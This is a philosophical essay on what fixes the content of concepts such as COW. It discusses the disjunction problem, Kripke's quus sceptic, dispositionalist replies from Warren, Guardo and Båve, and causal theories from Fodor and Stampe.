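# What fixes the content of a concept: use, reward and counterfactual responses

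## What is being asked when we ask what fixes a concept's content?

Metasemantics, a field between the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind, studies what makes words and mental states have the meanings they have. Semantics describes the meanings themselves. Someone who can think about cows has a mental item, perhaps a pattern of brain activity, that recurs in their thoughts about cows and that they can apply to things, such as an animal in a field or a shape on the horizon. Philosophers call such an item a concept and often write its name in capitals, as COW. Hardly anyone would dispute the semantic fact that COW is about cows. The metasemantic question is why it is about cows. Something in the thinker, or in the thinker's history or surroundings, has to make it a concept of cows rather than horses, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

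Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, traces the modern form of the puzzle to Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who identified aboutness as a peculiar feature of thoughts. A farmer can think about a cow on another continent, or one that will not be born for a century. Neither physics nor biology has a ready model for how a thought in the farmer's head can be linked to such a cow.

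David Lewis distinguished the two studies in 1970. One topic was a language as an abstract system that pairs symbols with parts of the world, and the other was the psychological and sociological facts that make one such system the language of a particular population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning*, which quotes the remark, compares the semanticist to an anthropologist who records a distant community's table manners. The anthropologist might also ask what makes one set of manners, rather than another, apply to a group, and adding entries to the list would not answer that. Likewise, two philosophers could agree on the content of every concept a farmer has and still disagree about what gives those concepts their content.

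Where exactly the border runs is less settled. For example, a chain of uses links a proper name to the occasion when somebody first bestowed it. García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, places such chains inside the name's meaning, whereas David Kaplan and Robert Stalnaker place them among the facts that explain why the name has its meaning. Some philosophers doubt that there is a principled border at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics*. The dispute matters little for COW, because its content needs explaining whichever side of the border the explanation falls on.

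### Content and the possibility of error

The content of a concept is what the concept is about, which here will mostly be a property or a thing. The content of COW is the property of being a cow. The concept's extension is the set of things it is true of, which is all cows, including the great majority that the thinker will never meet. Two concepts can have the same extension but different contents. In W. V. Quine's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, the animals with hearts are assumed to be exactly the animals with kidneys. A person might be certain that every creature with a heart has a heart but have no opinion about whether it has kidneys, so the two concepts seem to differ in content even though they are true of the same animals.

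Misrepresentation is applying a concept to something outside its extension. On a dark evening the farmer sees a horse behind a hedge and thinks that a cow has got out. The falsity of this thought helps to explain why the farmer goes out with a cow halter and comes back puzzled. Shea treats this kind of explanation as a central use of the idea of content, since correct representations help to explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones why it fails.

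The simplest theory, that a concept is about whatever causes its application, counts mistakes as correct applications. The horse behind the hedge caused the farmer to apply COW, so the theory puts horses seen on dark evenings in the extension of COW. The concept's content is then something like *cow or horse on a dark evening*, which makes the farmer right. The same reasoning applies to a large dog in fog or a cardboard cut-out on a hillside. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, considers the reverse case, in which a cow that looks like a horse causes the application of a symbol for horses, and concludes that a theory of this form can make no sense of error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory adds another "or" to the content for each such mistake.

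To be about cows, a concept has to be true of cows and false of other things, because having that content consists in making this division. If a theory makes every application of COW correct, whatever prompts it, the division disappears and the theory only redescribes the concept's causes. This is a worse failure than getting a few cases wrong. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats explaining how content arises and explaining how error is possible as one task.

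A theory of content must do more than leave room for error, because it could count the wrong thoughts as errors. A theory on which COW is about teapots, for example, allows for plenty of mistakes. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, proposes a modest check. Without a convincing explanation of how we came to be so wrong, a theory should not imply that people are usually radically mistaken about what their own or other people's thoughts are about. He compares a theory of water on which none of the stuff we call water is water, which is probably a theory of something else. The check allows ordinary opinion to be wrong in marginal cases, but what people ordinarily take a concept to be about, such as cows for COW, can still serve as the theory's target.

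### What the explanation may not assume

The easy answers to the metasemantic question say that COW is about cows because the farmer means cows by it, intends it for cows, or understands it that way. Something like this may be true of the word "cow", which plausibly owes its meaning to the thoughts that English speakers use it to express, much as a red octagon owes its meaning to an arrangement among drivers. Paul Grice's 1948 theory is of this kind. It holds that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that Grice did not explain how the intention itself came to be about anything.

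We can't explain a concept's content by appealing to the thinker's intentions, because an intention to use COW for cows is already a thought about cows. Nor can we appeal to the pictures of cows and the sound of lowing that COW calls up, because something must also make a mental picture a picture of a cow. Shea concludes that some mental representations must have contents they do not borrow from other representations.

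Dretske (2000) argues in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* that a recipe for thought cannot include somebody's interpretation of the thinker, because interpreting is a kind of thinking. He compares this to a cake recipe that lists a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients, which could not teach anyone what a cake is (the passage appears in *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). Naturalists accept this restriction and try to state what fixes content in terms that are, in Shea's summary, non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. Words like "means", "understands" and "correctly" may therefore appear in what their theories explain but not in the explanation.

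The restriction is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a theory holds that COW is about whatever causes it in good viewing conditions. Ryder observes that recognising a tuba may take bright light while recognising a star takes darkness, so a theorist who picks the right conditions for each concept has already relied on its content. Praise raises a similar difficulty. A parent who says "yes" when a child points at a cow already has the concept, so a theory that appeals to the parent's approval must either describe that approval by its effects on what the child does next or explain the parent's concept first.

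Jerry Fodor's reason for accepting the restriction, which Boghossian quotes, was that aboutness will not appear in the physicists' final list of basic properties: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian replies that this begs the question, since no one has shown that a property must depend on the physicists' list to be real. *Intentionality and Naturalism* raises a related doubt about whether the failure of naturalism would be alarming. It contends that there is no sense of "naturalise" in which we have good reason to expect failure and in which failure would also show that thoughts are not really about anything. These are fair objections to the more dramatic claims for naturalism, but they do little to make the circular answers more informative. A theory that explains COW by way of an understanding of cows remains a poor theory even if some contents have no naturalistic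 explanation.

### Four places to look

One candidate for what fixes a concept's content is the thinker's dispositions to use it. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. We describe dispositions with counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if things were different. For example, a farmer who has the concept COW would apply it to a Highland bull, would not apply it to a goat, and would infer that anything it applies to eats grass.

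Other theories start from what causes us to apply a concept. Seeing cows reliably brings COW to mind, and on this approach COW is about cows because of that connection, or because of a refined version of it that excludes horses we mistake for cows.

Reward and punishment might also fix a concept's content. A child who applies COW to a cow may get a smile, and one who applies it to a horse may get a correction. The pattern of past outcomes, or of outcomes that would follow if the child applied the concept, might therefore distinguish right applications from wrong ones.

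The last candidate is selected function, the effect for which natural selection, learning or a similar process favoured a trait. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. Teleosemantic theories, which derive content from selected functions, are meant to explain false thoughts in the same way, as cases in which something fails to do what its kind was selected to do.

The four overlap, since reward can be a process of selection and nearly every account of dispositions involves causes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides theories into upstream ones, which explain a state's content by the information it carries about its causes, and downstream ones, which explain it by the state's effects. He thinks upstream theories work well for perception but have trouble with abstract concepts such as democracy, while downstream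 theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave content indeterminate. He also notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two.

### The target and its lookalikes

We can see what each theory can do by comparing the target with a lookalike, meaning a rival candidate for the concept's content that fits the same, or nearly the same, facts. We list the facts that the theory counts as relevant and check whether any of them differs between the two.

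Suppose the theory counts only what has caused the farmer to apply COW so far, and let the lookalike be *cow or horse on a dark evening*. These causes include many cows and one horse. The horse fits the lookalike but not the target, so the facts favour the wrong candidate. If the horse had never caused the farmer to apply COW, the causes would include only cows, which fit both candidates equally, and the theory would provide no way to choose between them. This second result is indeterminacy, where no fact decides between rival contents. To pass, a theory needs a difference that favours the target and a reason, given in advance, why that kind of difference should count.

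A theory of content can leave some ties between candidate contents unresolved without failing. Shea asks only that contents be as determinate as our explanations of success and failure require. Perhaps we can explain everything a frog does without deciding whether the signal that makes it snap is about flies, food or small dark moving things. But if the farmer's concept COW is indeterminate between cows and horses on dark evenings, we can no longer explain what happened with the halter.

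Lookalikes also vary in how hard they are to shake off, and three grades of them are worth keeping apart.

Some rival contents are merely *untested*, because nothing in the actual history has separated them from the target, though something could. Suppose a child lives on a remote farm where every cow is brown. Everything the child has applied COW to, and everything the child has earned a smile for, was both a cow and a brown cow. A theory confined to that history cannot determine whether COW is about cows or brown cows. The child's response to a black cow would settle the matter, and if the child would apply COW to one, that is already true of the child today, even if no black cow ever appears. Theories that admit counterfactuals can therefore appeal to facts that purely historical theories cannot. Saul Kripke challenged how far such facts can help, using "quus", an invented operation that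 agrees with addition on every sum anyone has worked out.

Others are *undetectable*, meaning they differ from the target only in cases where the thinker cannot detect the difference. For example, a mechanical cow might be so well made that the farmer would apply COW to it after any examination the farmer could carry out. Here the target is *cow* and the lookalike is *thing that passes for a cow*. Adding more of the farmer's responses, actual or possible, does not favor the target, since they all fit the lookalike. How many lookalikes belong in this grade depends on what counts as an examination. If the farmer would stop applying COW to the mechanical cow after a vet's report, and the theory counts responses to vets, then the mechanical cow was only untested.

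If a thinker can't detect any difference between a thing and its lookalike, something other than the thinker's responses has to fix which one the concept is about. Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, suggests that causal history might do this. A snapshot of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as much, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imagined planet with a liquid that passes for water in every ordinary way, poses the same kind of problem for concepts.

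The hardest lookalikes are the *inseparable* ones, which coincide with the target in every possible case. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so a theory that counts only which figures prompt a concept, or which applications bring a reward, will produce the same list for *three-angled* as for *three-sided*. There might still be a difference inside the thinker, if one person reaches the verdict by counting corners and another by counting edges. But a philosopher who holds that properties which coincide in every possible case are a single property will say that the two concepts have the same content, reached by different routes. COW has inseparable lookalikes too, such as *cow, in a world where seven is a prime number*, and a theory of content should explain why that is not what the farmer is thinking about, or why it would make no difference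 if it were.

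## Do our dispositions to use a word settle what it means?

A child who has seen only brown cows may be ready to call a black one a cow, and this readiness seems to be part of what the child means by the word. Semantic dispositionalism is the view that what we mean by our words consists in such dispositions. Philosophers have tested it mainly on arithmetic, where the right answers are easy to identify. In its simplest form, the view is that a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if, for any numbers x and y, the speaker is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with their sum. The matching claim about "cow" is that a speaker means *cow* by it if and only if the speaker is disposed to apply it to cows and nothing else.

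These claims are about words, but they apply in much the same way to concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats words and thoughts interchangeably, because the arguments rely on features of content and would apply to anything that has content. An argument that defeats a dispositional account of the word "cow" would also defeat a dispositional account of the concept COW.

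### 125 or 5?

Kripke set out the main difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), through a sceptic whose argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that a farmer has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. The farmer now has 68 cows and 57 sheep, works out 68 + 57 for the first time and gets 125. The sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because what the farmer has always meant by "+" is a different function, quus:

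x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything the farmer has done so far fits both functions. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 111 for 55 and 56. They differ only for sums like 68 + 57.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical correctness from metalinguistic correctness, which is whether an answer fits what the speaker means by the sign. The sceptic disputes only the second. The sceptic also allows the farmer a perfect memory, so the puzzle isn't about how we know what we meant. Kripke thought the suggestion "absolutely wild" and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the farmer must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is.

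The farmer might mention a rule learned at school, which was to count out two heaps of stones, push them together and count them all. But the farmer has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about what the farmer means by "count".

Past use therefore can't show whether the farmer meant addition or quus, because the two agree on every sum the farmer had done. But even before the question came up, the farmer was disposed to answer 125, which fits addition and not quus. This disposition is a good answer to quus as Kripke first defined it, though Kripke had three reasons for thinking that the answer would fail.

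### Sums too long to finish

The sceptic can move the point at which the two functions diverge. Quus can agree with addition for all numbers small enough for the farmer to have any disposition to add them, and give 5 after that. Some numbers are so long that the farmer would die before reading them to the end, so the farmer isn't disposed to give any answer when asked to add two of them. All the farmer's dispositions, including those never exercised, now fit both functions. Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that this holds even if the farmer has infinitely many dispositions, because they cover only a finite part of addition.

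Blackburn (1984) replied in *The Individual Strikes Back* that ordinary dispositions cover more cases than we might think. A glass is disposed to break if struck, even in the endless places where nobody will ever strike it. It would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, a star system more than four light years away, but we can still say that it would break if struck there. Perhaps the farmer likewise has an extended disposition to give the sum of enormous numbers. The farmer would give it if the dispositions that work for small numbers could operate on large ones, and the sum would be whatever the farmer's usual procedures produced after enough repetitions.

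The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the word "procedures", because using a procedure means following a rule, and whether the farmer follows the rule for addition is what is in question. Boghossian, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), criticizes the comparison with a glass. A glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of physical object as it is here, but to add the enormous numbers, the farmer might need a brain the size of the universe, which no finite animal could have. With such a brain the farmer could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that the farmer has the ability to be world champion. Guardo makes a similar point about a diamond cup. It would break if it were given the structure of ordinary glass and then struck, but that does not make it fragile now.

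It is also unclear what the farmer would say with an enlarged brain. We expect the sum because we assume that the farmer means addition. A farmer who meant quus would presumably answer 5 with the same brain. Kripke concluded that the counterfactual is true only because of what the farmer means, so it can't explain what the farmer means. Together, these replies seem to answer Blackburn's proposal, though they leave open whether the farmer's actual dispositions, taken together, might be enough to settle what the farmer means.

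### Errors that have become habits

A pupil who always forgets to carry is asked for 19 + 19. The pupil adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to call this a mistake, but the pupil's answers perfectly fit a different function, addition without carrying. This is another case of the disjunction problem, because if the pupil's dispositions determine what the pupil means by "+", then it means that function and 28 is correct.

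Counting only what people are disposed to say when they are rested, sober and paying attention would exclude many mistakes, but alert people still make some. Counting only conditions in which people make no mistakes would be circular, because a mistake is an answer that doesn't fit what the speaker means, and meaning is what we are trying to explain. False beliefs cause a similar problem. Boghossian (1989) observed that all sorts of background beliefs affect what we take ourselves to be seeing. Someone who believes that cows have manes may call a horse a cow even in perfect light, and we can't exclude that false belief without first saying what it is about.

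### What a speaker ought to say

Kripke's remaining objection is that the relation between meaning and use is "normative, not descriptive". If the farmer means addition, the farmer *should* say 125, but a disposition only concerns what the farmer *would* say.

The strength of this argument depends on what kind of "should" is involved. Some philosophers think that meaning creates obligations that hold whatever the speaker wants, and Daniel Whiting has defended a version in which other considerations can outweigh them. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, disagree. A farmer who means addition and writes 5 on a form to annoy a tax inspector has written something false, and may have broken the law, but it isn't obvious that the farmer has also violated an obligation created by meaning addition.

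On a weaker reading, meaning determines which answers are correct, and a speaker ought to give those answers if they want to tell the truth. Hardly anyone denies this, and *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* treats "normativity of meaning" as just a new label for this familiar phenomenon. But on this reading the objection adds little to the previous two, which already required an account of meaning to identify the correct answers.

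Others take Kripke's complaint to be about justification. When we answer 125, we don't feel that we are leaping in the dark, and, as Crispin Wright stresses, we usually know what we mean without effort or inference. It would be odd if this were knowledge of our own dispositions, which other people often notice before we do. A dispositionalist could reply that people knew they were drinking water long before anyone knew that it was H2O. This reply works better for someone who offers dispositionalism as a discovery about what meaning is than for someone who offers it as an analysis of the concept of meaning, which is how Guardo understands the view.

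### Warren's repair

Jared Warren tried to rescue dispositionalism in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), whose title uses a common nickname for Kripke's version of Wittgenstein. He deals with finitude first, without supposing that anyone has a bigger brain. The farmer can answer 2 + 3 immediately, and can work out 1,091 + 2,906 column by column to get 3,997. The farmer has no disposition to reach an answer in either way for a sum too long to finish in a lifetime, but is still disposed to carry out each individual step, which is to add a pair of digits, write down the result and carry the one if necessary. Warren says that the farmer therefore has a *composite* disposition to give the sum, meaning that the sum would result if all these linked dispositions were manifested.

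This works only if the farmer is disposed to get each step right, but people make mistakes in single steps too. Warren therefore accepts that the solution to finitude depends on a solution to error. The solution to error has three parts, and the account here follows Guardo and Berg (2025), *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*.

Warren considers only *normal* situations, in which nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. For example, the speaker isn't drunk or exhausted, and the air contains no mind-altering chemicals. Oxygen also affects our thinking, but Warren can say that it doesn't interfere, because our cognitive mechanisms evolved in its presence. In normal situations, the speaker's disposition to answer with the sum must be *general*, meaning that they give that answer in the overwhelming majority of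 cases, though not necessarily all. It must also be *stable*, meaning that the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as the speaker keeps rechecking the sum. On Warren's account, a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if their dispositions to answer with the sum, including composite dispositions, are general and stable in normal situations.

Occasional slips now count as mistakes. If the farmer forgets to carry in the seventeenth column, this is an error in addition, because in normal situations the farmer reliably carries there. But the pupil never carries, and if rechecking always gives 28, Warren's conditions seem to imply that the pupil means something other than addition, which is the result we were trying to avoid.

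Berg argues that the stability condition also admits functions that resemble addition. Suppose that the farmer works out 68 + 57 over and over, and answers 125 every time. On a rival function, the correct answer is 5 at every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth and so on) and 125 at the rest. The farmer's answers don't fit the rival at the prime-numbered attempts, but primes become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 among the first hundred numbers and fewer than eight per hundred among the first million. The proportion of misfits therefore tends towards zero, as the condition requires. Warren could reply that addition fits all the farmer's answers while the rival fits only most of them, and that the better fit should be preferred. That principle would be risky, since the function that best fits a real speaker's answers includes the speaker's mistakes.

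According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren can't use the idea of a normal situation to settle which function a speaker means. Someone with all the right dispositions might mean addition and answer correctly, or might mean one of the infinitely many other functions and, in normal situations, answer incorrectly. To exclude all those other functions, the entry argues, we would have to include in our description of normal situations that the speaker means addition, which would make the account circular.

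As it stands, this objection relies on the unsupported assumption that someone could have these dispositions and mean something else. Warren will deny this, because on Warren's view meaning addition consists in having these dispositions. The objection would be stronger with an example in which someone has one without the other.

Berg imagines somebody calling some cows "horses" on a foggy night. The situation isn't normal, and Berg argues that Warren can't explain what the speaker means in it. This objection seems answerable, since the speaker still has the dispositions they would show in daylight, just as a glass packed in wool is still fragile. Berg adapts a more troubling example from Putnam, about someone who can't tell elms from beeches. On a clear day, this person consistently calls trees of both kinds "elms", while believing that elms and beeches are different and that "elm" applies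 only to one of them. Warren's conditions hold, so "elm" should mean *elm or beech* when this person uses it. Yet the speaker would readily agree that calling beeches "elms" was a mistake.

### Which dispositions count?

The same farmer might be disposed to answer 125 when sober and 115 when drunk. The farmer has both dispositions now, but dispositionalists think that only the sober one bears on what "+" means. Guardo asks why, and calls this challenge the Privilege Argument. Even if Warren's conditions select exactly the dispositions that fit addition, it follows only that "+" means addition if those dispositions fix meaning. We still need a reason to think that they do, and Guardo thinks this reason is missing.

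Saying that the sober dispositions count because they lead to the right answers is circular. Which answers are right depends on what "+" means, and that depends on which dispositions count. We could say instead that they count because they belong to ideal conditions, but there are several ways to describe those conditions. If they include a far larger brain, the farmer may get every sum right, but not because of any disposition the farmer has now. If they include only a longer life and unlimited paper, the dispositions are the farmer's own, but incorrigibly bad adders will still add badly. Choosing a third description because it gets the sums right would assume that "+" means addition.

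Guardo thinks it more promising to appeal to standard conditions, the ones in which we usually speak, but doubts that being usual gives a disposition any authority. Composite dispositions are a further problem, because the farmer might have an ordinary disposition to reach a wrong answer to some long sum and only a composite disposition to reach the right one. Guardo compares having the ordinary disposition to owning a house, and having the composite one to owning the bricks for a house, and sees no reason why the composite one should count for more.

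Guardo argues that we routinely make this demand of other theories. For example, neuroscientists who say that the neocortex stores our general knowledge can point to brain scans and to patients with lesions to explain why they picked that part of the brain. The point is fair, and the Privilege Argument looks to me like the most serious objection to Warren, although Guardo doesn't claim to have shown that it can't be answered.

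Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, goes further and argues that no selection of dispositions would be enough to settle what a word means. Grus is a function that gives the sum of two numbers up to a certain moment and 5 afterwards. Even if people had already answered every possible addition problem, their answers before that moment would fit grus as well as addition. Guardo thinks that our dispositions could tell the two apart only if they included dates, such as a disposition to answer 125 if asked on one's fiftieth birthday. On Guardo's view, such a disposition would have to refer to the birthday, so its content would also need explaining. This last step is doubtful, because a glass is disposed to break if someone drops it next Tuesday, even though it doesn't represent Tuesdays.

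### A few basic habits

One possible answer to the Privilege Argument is that some dispositions explain others. The farmer's normal way of adding, combined with the effects of drink, explains why the drunk farmer says 115. It would be much harder to explain the sober answers from the drunk ones.

Paul Horwich's use theory of meaning, set out in *Meaning* (1998), relies on this sort of priority. Horwich thinks that, for each word, a basic regularity governs when we accept sentences containing it. This regularity gives the word its meaning and, together with our other beliefs and circumstances, explains everything else we do with the word. For "and", the regularity is roughly that we accept "p and q" when we accept both p and q. For "red", it includes a readiness to accept "that is red" when looking at something clearly red. Mistakes come from our other beliefs and circumstances. If each word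 does have such a regularity, the theory gives a reason to privilege certain dispositions without presupposing which answers are correct.

The basic habits can be undemanding. Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, accepts that error and finitude refute the version of dispositionalism that Kripke discussed, but thinks it was never a good version. Meaning *prime* by "prime" surely doesn't require a disposition to tell, of every number, whether it is prime. On Båve's alternative, to have the concept AND is to have a concept with which you would immediately infer either part from "p and q", and "p and q" from the two parts, if you had considered the inference for long enough and had no motivating reason against it. These inferences are too simple for mistakes like forgetting to carry when adding. Båve allows for the occasional misfiring neuron by requiring only that the counterfactuals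 be true often enough.

Båve also mentions an inference that might do the same for addition. We infer "there are m + n things that are F or G" from "there are m Fs and n Gs" and "no F is a G". The farmer with 68 cows and 57 sheep concludes that there are 68 + 57 animals. If "+" stood for quus, this conclusion would mean that there are 5 animals in a field that contains 125. The proposal also gives the right result for the pupil who never carries. The pupil agrees that 19 cows and 19 sheep make 19 + 19 animals, and there are 38 of them, so 28 is a mistake by the pupil's own standards.

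This seems the most promising form of dispositionalism, but a version of the finitude problem remains. The farmer can make the inference only with numbers the farmer can take in. We could say that the farmer accepts it for *all* numbers, but then "all" has to cover numbers the farmer can't take in, and the sceptic will ask what makes it cover them.

Horwich would reject the demand that we deduce from the basic regularity in our use of "plus" that it stands for addition rather than quus. In his view, it is trivial that "plus" stands for plus, and anyone who uses the word can know it. His position is consistent, and it plausibly holds that two people mean the same thing when their words have the same basic regularity. But it does not explain why that shared regularity should make their word stand for addition rather than a similar function such as quus.

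### What we would say if we knew everything

The person who mixes up elms and beeches would stop calling beeches "elms" after learning more about trees. Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado build a theory on this. *Zebras, Intransigence & Semantic Apocalypse* (Andow 2016) describes it as the view that an expression means whatever the speaker would be disposed to apply it to if they had all the relevant information. A speaker has all the relevant information when nothing more they could learn would change how they apply the expression.

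The theory accounts well for error, since a mistake is an application that the speaker would withdraw after learning more. It also leaves fewer lookalikes undetectable, because it includes how the farmer would respond to a vet's report on the mechanical cow. Although the theory appeals to an imaginary, well-informed farmer, it still bases meaning on the real one, who already has second-order dispositions to change their use of the word in response to new facts.

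Andow doubts that these dispositions lead to a single result, because the order in which we learn things may matter. In an example from Henry Jackman, zoologists around 1820 introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya, and a few years later named a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and shade into one another, and came to regard them as two races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Andow finds it a little optimistic to expect, as a defender might, that the zoologists would come to agree once they also learned about each other's paths of discovery.

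A person's information may also count as complete too soon. Andow imagines someone who applies "God" to the sun and might come to believe that everyone outside the faith is lying. After that, no evidence would change how this person uses the word, so by the theory's definition their information would be complete. Had they learned other things first, they might have ended up with a different, equally fixed use. Andow's last worry concerns words like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists dropped the word when they learned more. If we knew everything, we might drop most of our words, and what we would then apply them to would be a poor guide to what we mean now.

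These cases may be exceptional, but a difficulty that Berg raises in passing applies to every word. Information itself has content, which the theory must also explain. To learn that the animal behind the hedge neighs, for example, the farmer needs a concept of neighing. If the information includes the fact that the animal is not a cow, the farmer's refusal to apply COW explains nothing. Complete information might therefore explain the content of ELM for a thinker who already has many other concepts, but it can't explain how a thinker's concepts come to have any content at all. We could replace the information with closer looks, looks in better light and other encounters that we can describe without mentioning content, but the theory would then be close to the causal theories.

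### Agreement and correction

Someone who is unsure about elms asks a forester. This suggests that an answer is correct if it agrees with what the community says. On this view, the pupil's 28 is wrong because everyone else says 38.

We can take account of correction without giving up individual dispositions, because a willingness to defer to the forester is itself one of the speaker's dispositions. Berg objects that the standard of correctness now lies outside the speaker, and that we still need to explain how the community came to have it. This objection seems right, because deference can explain how "elm" has its usual meaning for people who can't recognise an elm, but the foresters can't all get their meaning by deferring to other foresters.

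Communities also make mistakes. In a standard example from Boghossian, a cow looks so much like a horse in bad light that almost anyone standing where the speaker is would call it a horse. The community then shares the speaker's disposition, so if agreement settled what "horse" means, the word would correctly apply to the cow. Appealing to the community doesn't solve the problem of finitude either, because some sums are too long for all of humanity to finish.

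Kripke's own proposal, which he attributes to Wittgenstein and calls a sceptical solution, uses the community differently. On this view, no fact about the farmer constitutes meaning addition by "+", but we are entitled to *say* that the farmer means addition if the farmer's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and the wrong ones are not too bizarre. This practice is useful because it helps us to know, when we want to buy five apples, whether the grocer counts as we do. The solution gives us no grounds for saying that someone considered in isolation means anything by a word, which is why Kripke connects it with Wittgenstein's argument against a private language.

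Boghossian's example is a weaker objection here, since Kripke isn't claiming that agreement makes an answer true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different objection, which it traces to Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller. If "the farmer means addition" doesn't state a fact, it must have some other use, and there must be conditions in which it is right to say it. The rule might be to say it when the farmer's answers agree with ours. Or it might be to do that until the end of the century, and after that to say it when they disagree. Our practice so far fits both rules. Only a fact of the kind that the sceptical solution gave up could make the first rule ours. Without such a fact, the solution doesn't explain when we should say that anyone means anything.

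*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts more of the sceptic's conclusion. It argues that we should think of meaning as agreement in dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, as stability of dispositions, rather than in terms of correct and incorrect use. Communication would still be possible, because people would still respond in similar ways, but nothing would count as misrepresentation. If the whole village took the horse behind the hedge for a cow, everyone's responses would agree, but the farmer who went to fetch it with a cow halter would still come back puzzled.

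### Does the leftover uncertainty matter?

Dispositions can rule out quus in its original form and perhaps, with the help of Båve's inference, the pupil's addition without carrying. They seem unable to rule out functions that differ from addition only for numbers that nobody could ever handle. This may not matter if, as Shea proposes, contents need only be as determinate as our explanations of success and failure require, since nobody's success or failure will ever depend on a sum too long to read.

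But we also use "+" to make general claims, such as "there is no largest sum". This is true of addition, since adding one to any sum gives a larger one. Quus does have a largest result, because all its results are less than twice the number at which it diverges from addition, however large that number is. If our dispositions don't determine which function "+" stands for, they don't determine whether "there is no largest sum" is true. Someone who thinks it plainly is true must either add something to the dispositions, such as David Lewis's idea that addition is a more natural function than quus, or conclude that facts about meaning don't reduce to anything more basic.

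## Is a concept about whatever would cause us to apply it?

Cows reflect light into the farmer's eyes and bring COW to mind, and causal theories try to explain the concept's content by this connection. Numbers don't cause anything, so nothing in the farmer's surroundings could have tied "+" to addition in the way that smoke is tied to fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, defenders of causal theories usually claim to give only sufficient conditions for a concept to have a certain content. The concept of addition may therefore get its content in some other way.

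Jerry Fodor called the simplest version of this view the crude causal theory. As Robert Cummins states it in *Covariance II*, a particular occurrence of a concept denotes whatever caused it, and the concept in general expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur.

As we have seen, this theory implies that applying COW to a horse behind a hedge is correct. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on the example. Suppose the state of affairs that would make a thought true is the one that caused the thought. Only something actual can be a cause. A picture can resemble a unicorn that never existed, but such a unicorn can't have produced the picture. So the state of affairs that caused the thought must have obtained, and the thought must be true. The theory therefore can't specify what would make a false thought true.

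The word "reliably" doesn't exclude horses from the extension of the farmer's concept COW, even though horses seldom make the farmer think of cows. Cummins points out that we can make any cause reliable by describing it in enough detail. This horse, behind this hedge, in this much light, would bring COW to the farmer's mind every time. Some mistakes are reliable even without a detailed description. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse has a concept that shrews reliably cause, so the crude theory counts shrews in its extension.

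If a concept is about whatever reliably causes it, its extension may also be too narrow. Most cows never cause anything in the farmer's mind, and if the extension included only those that did, COW might be about the cows of one parish. The theorist therefore has to say that any cow *would* cause COW if it had a fair chance, and explain what counts as a fair chance.

### Thoughts of absent things

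Talk of dogs may remind the farmer of a missing cat. The conversation then causes the farmer to use CAT when no cat is present, so on the crude theory CAT is about *cat or talk of dogs*. Yet the farmer hasn't made a mistake, such as taking the conversation for a cat.

The other half of the disjunction problem is that thoughts can prompt other thoughts. Boghossian gives the example of a thought about platypuses that leads someone to think about cows, which would make COW mean *cow or platypus-thought*. Fodor used "robustness" for the fact that a concept keeps its content whatever prompts it. A theory that excluded every error would still have to account for thoughts prompted by other thoughts, which probably make up most of our thinking.

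### Good light and a clear view

Perhaps COW is about whatever would cause it in good conditions. Dennis Stampe proposed a theory of this kind in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with tree rings. Twelve rings show that a tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, since a tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible season. Similarly, the farmer's COW shows that a cow is present if it is daylight, the animal is close, nothing blocks the view and the farmer is sober. COW is therefore not about horses, even if the farmer applies it to them on dark nights.

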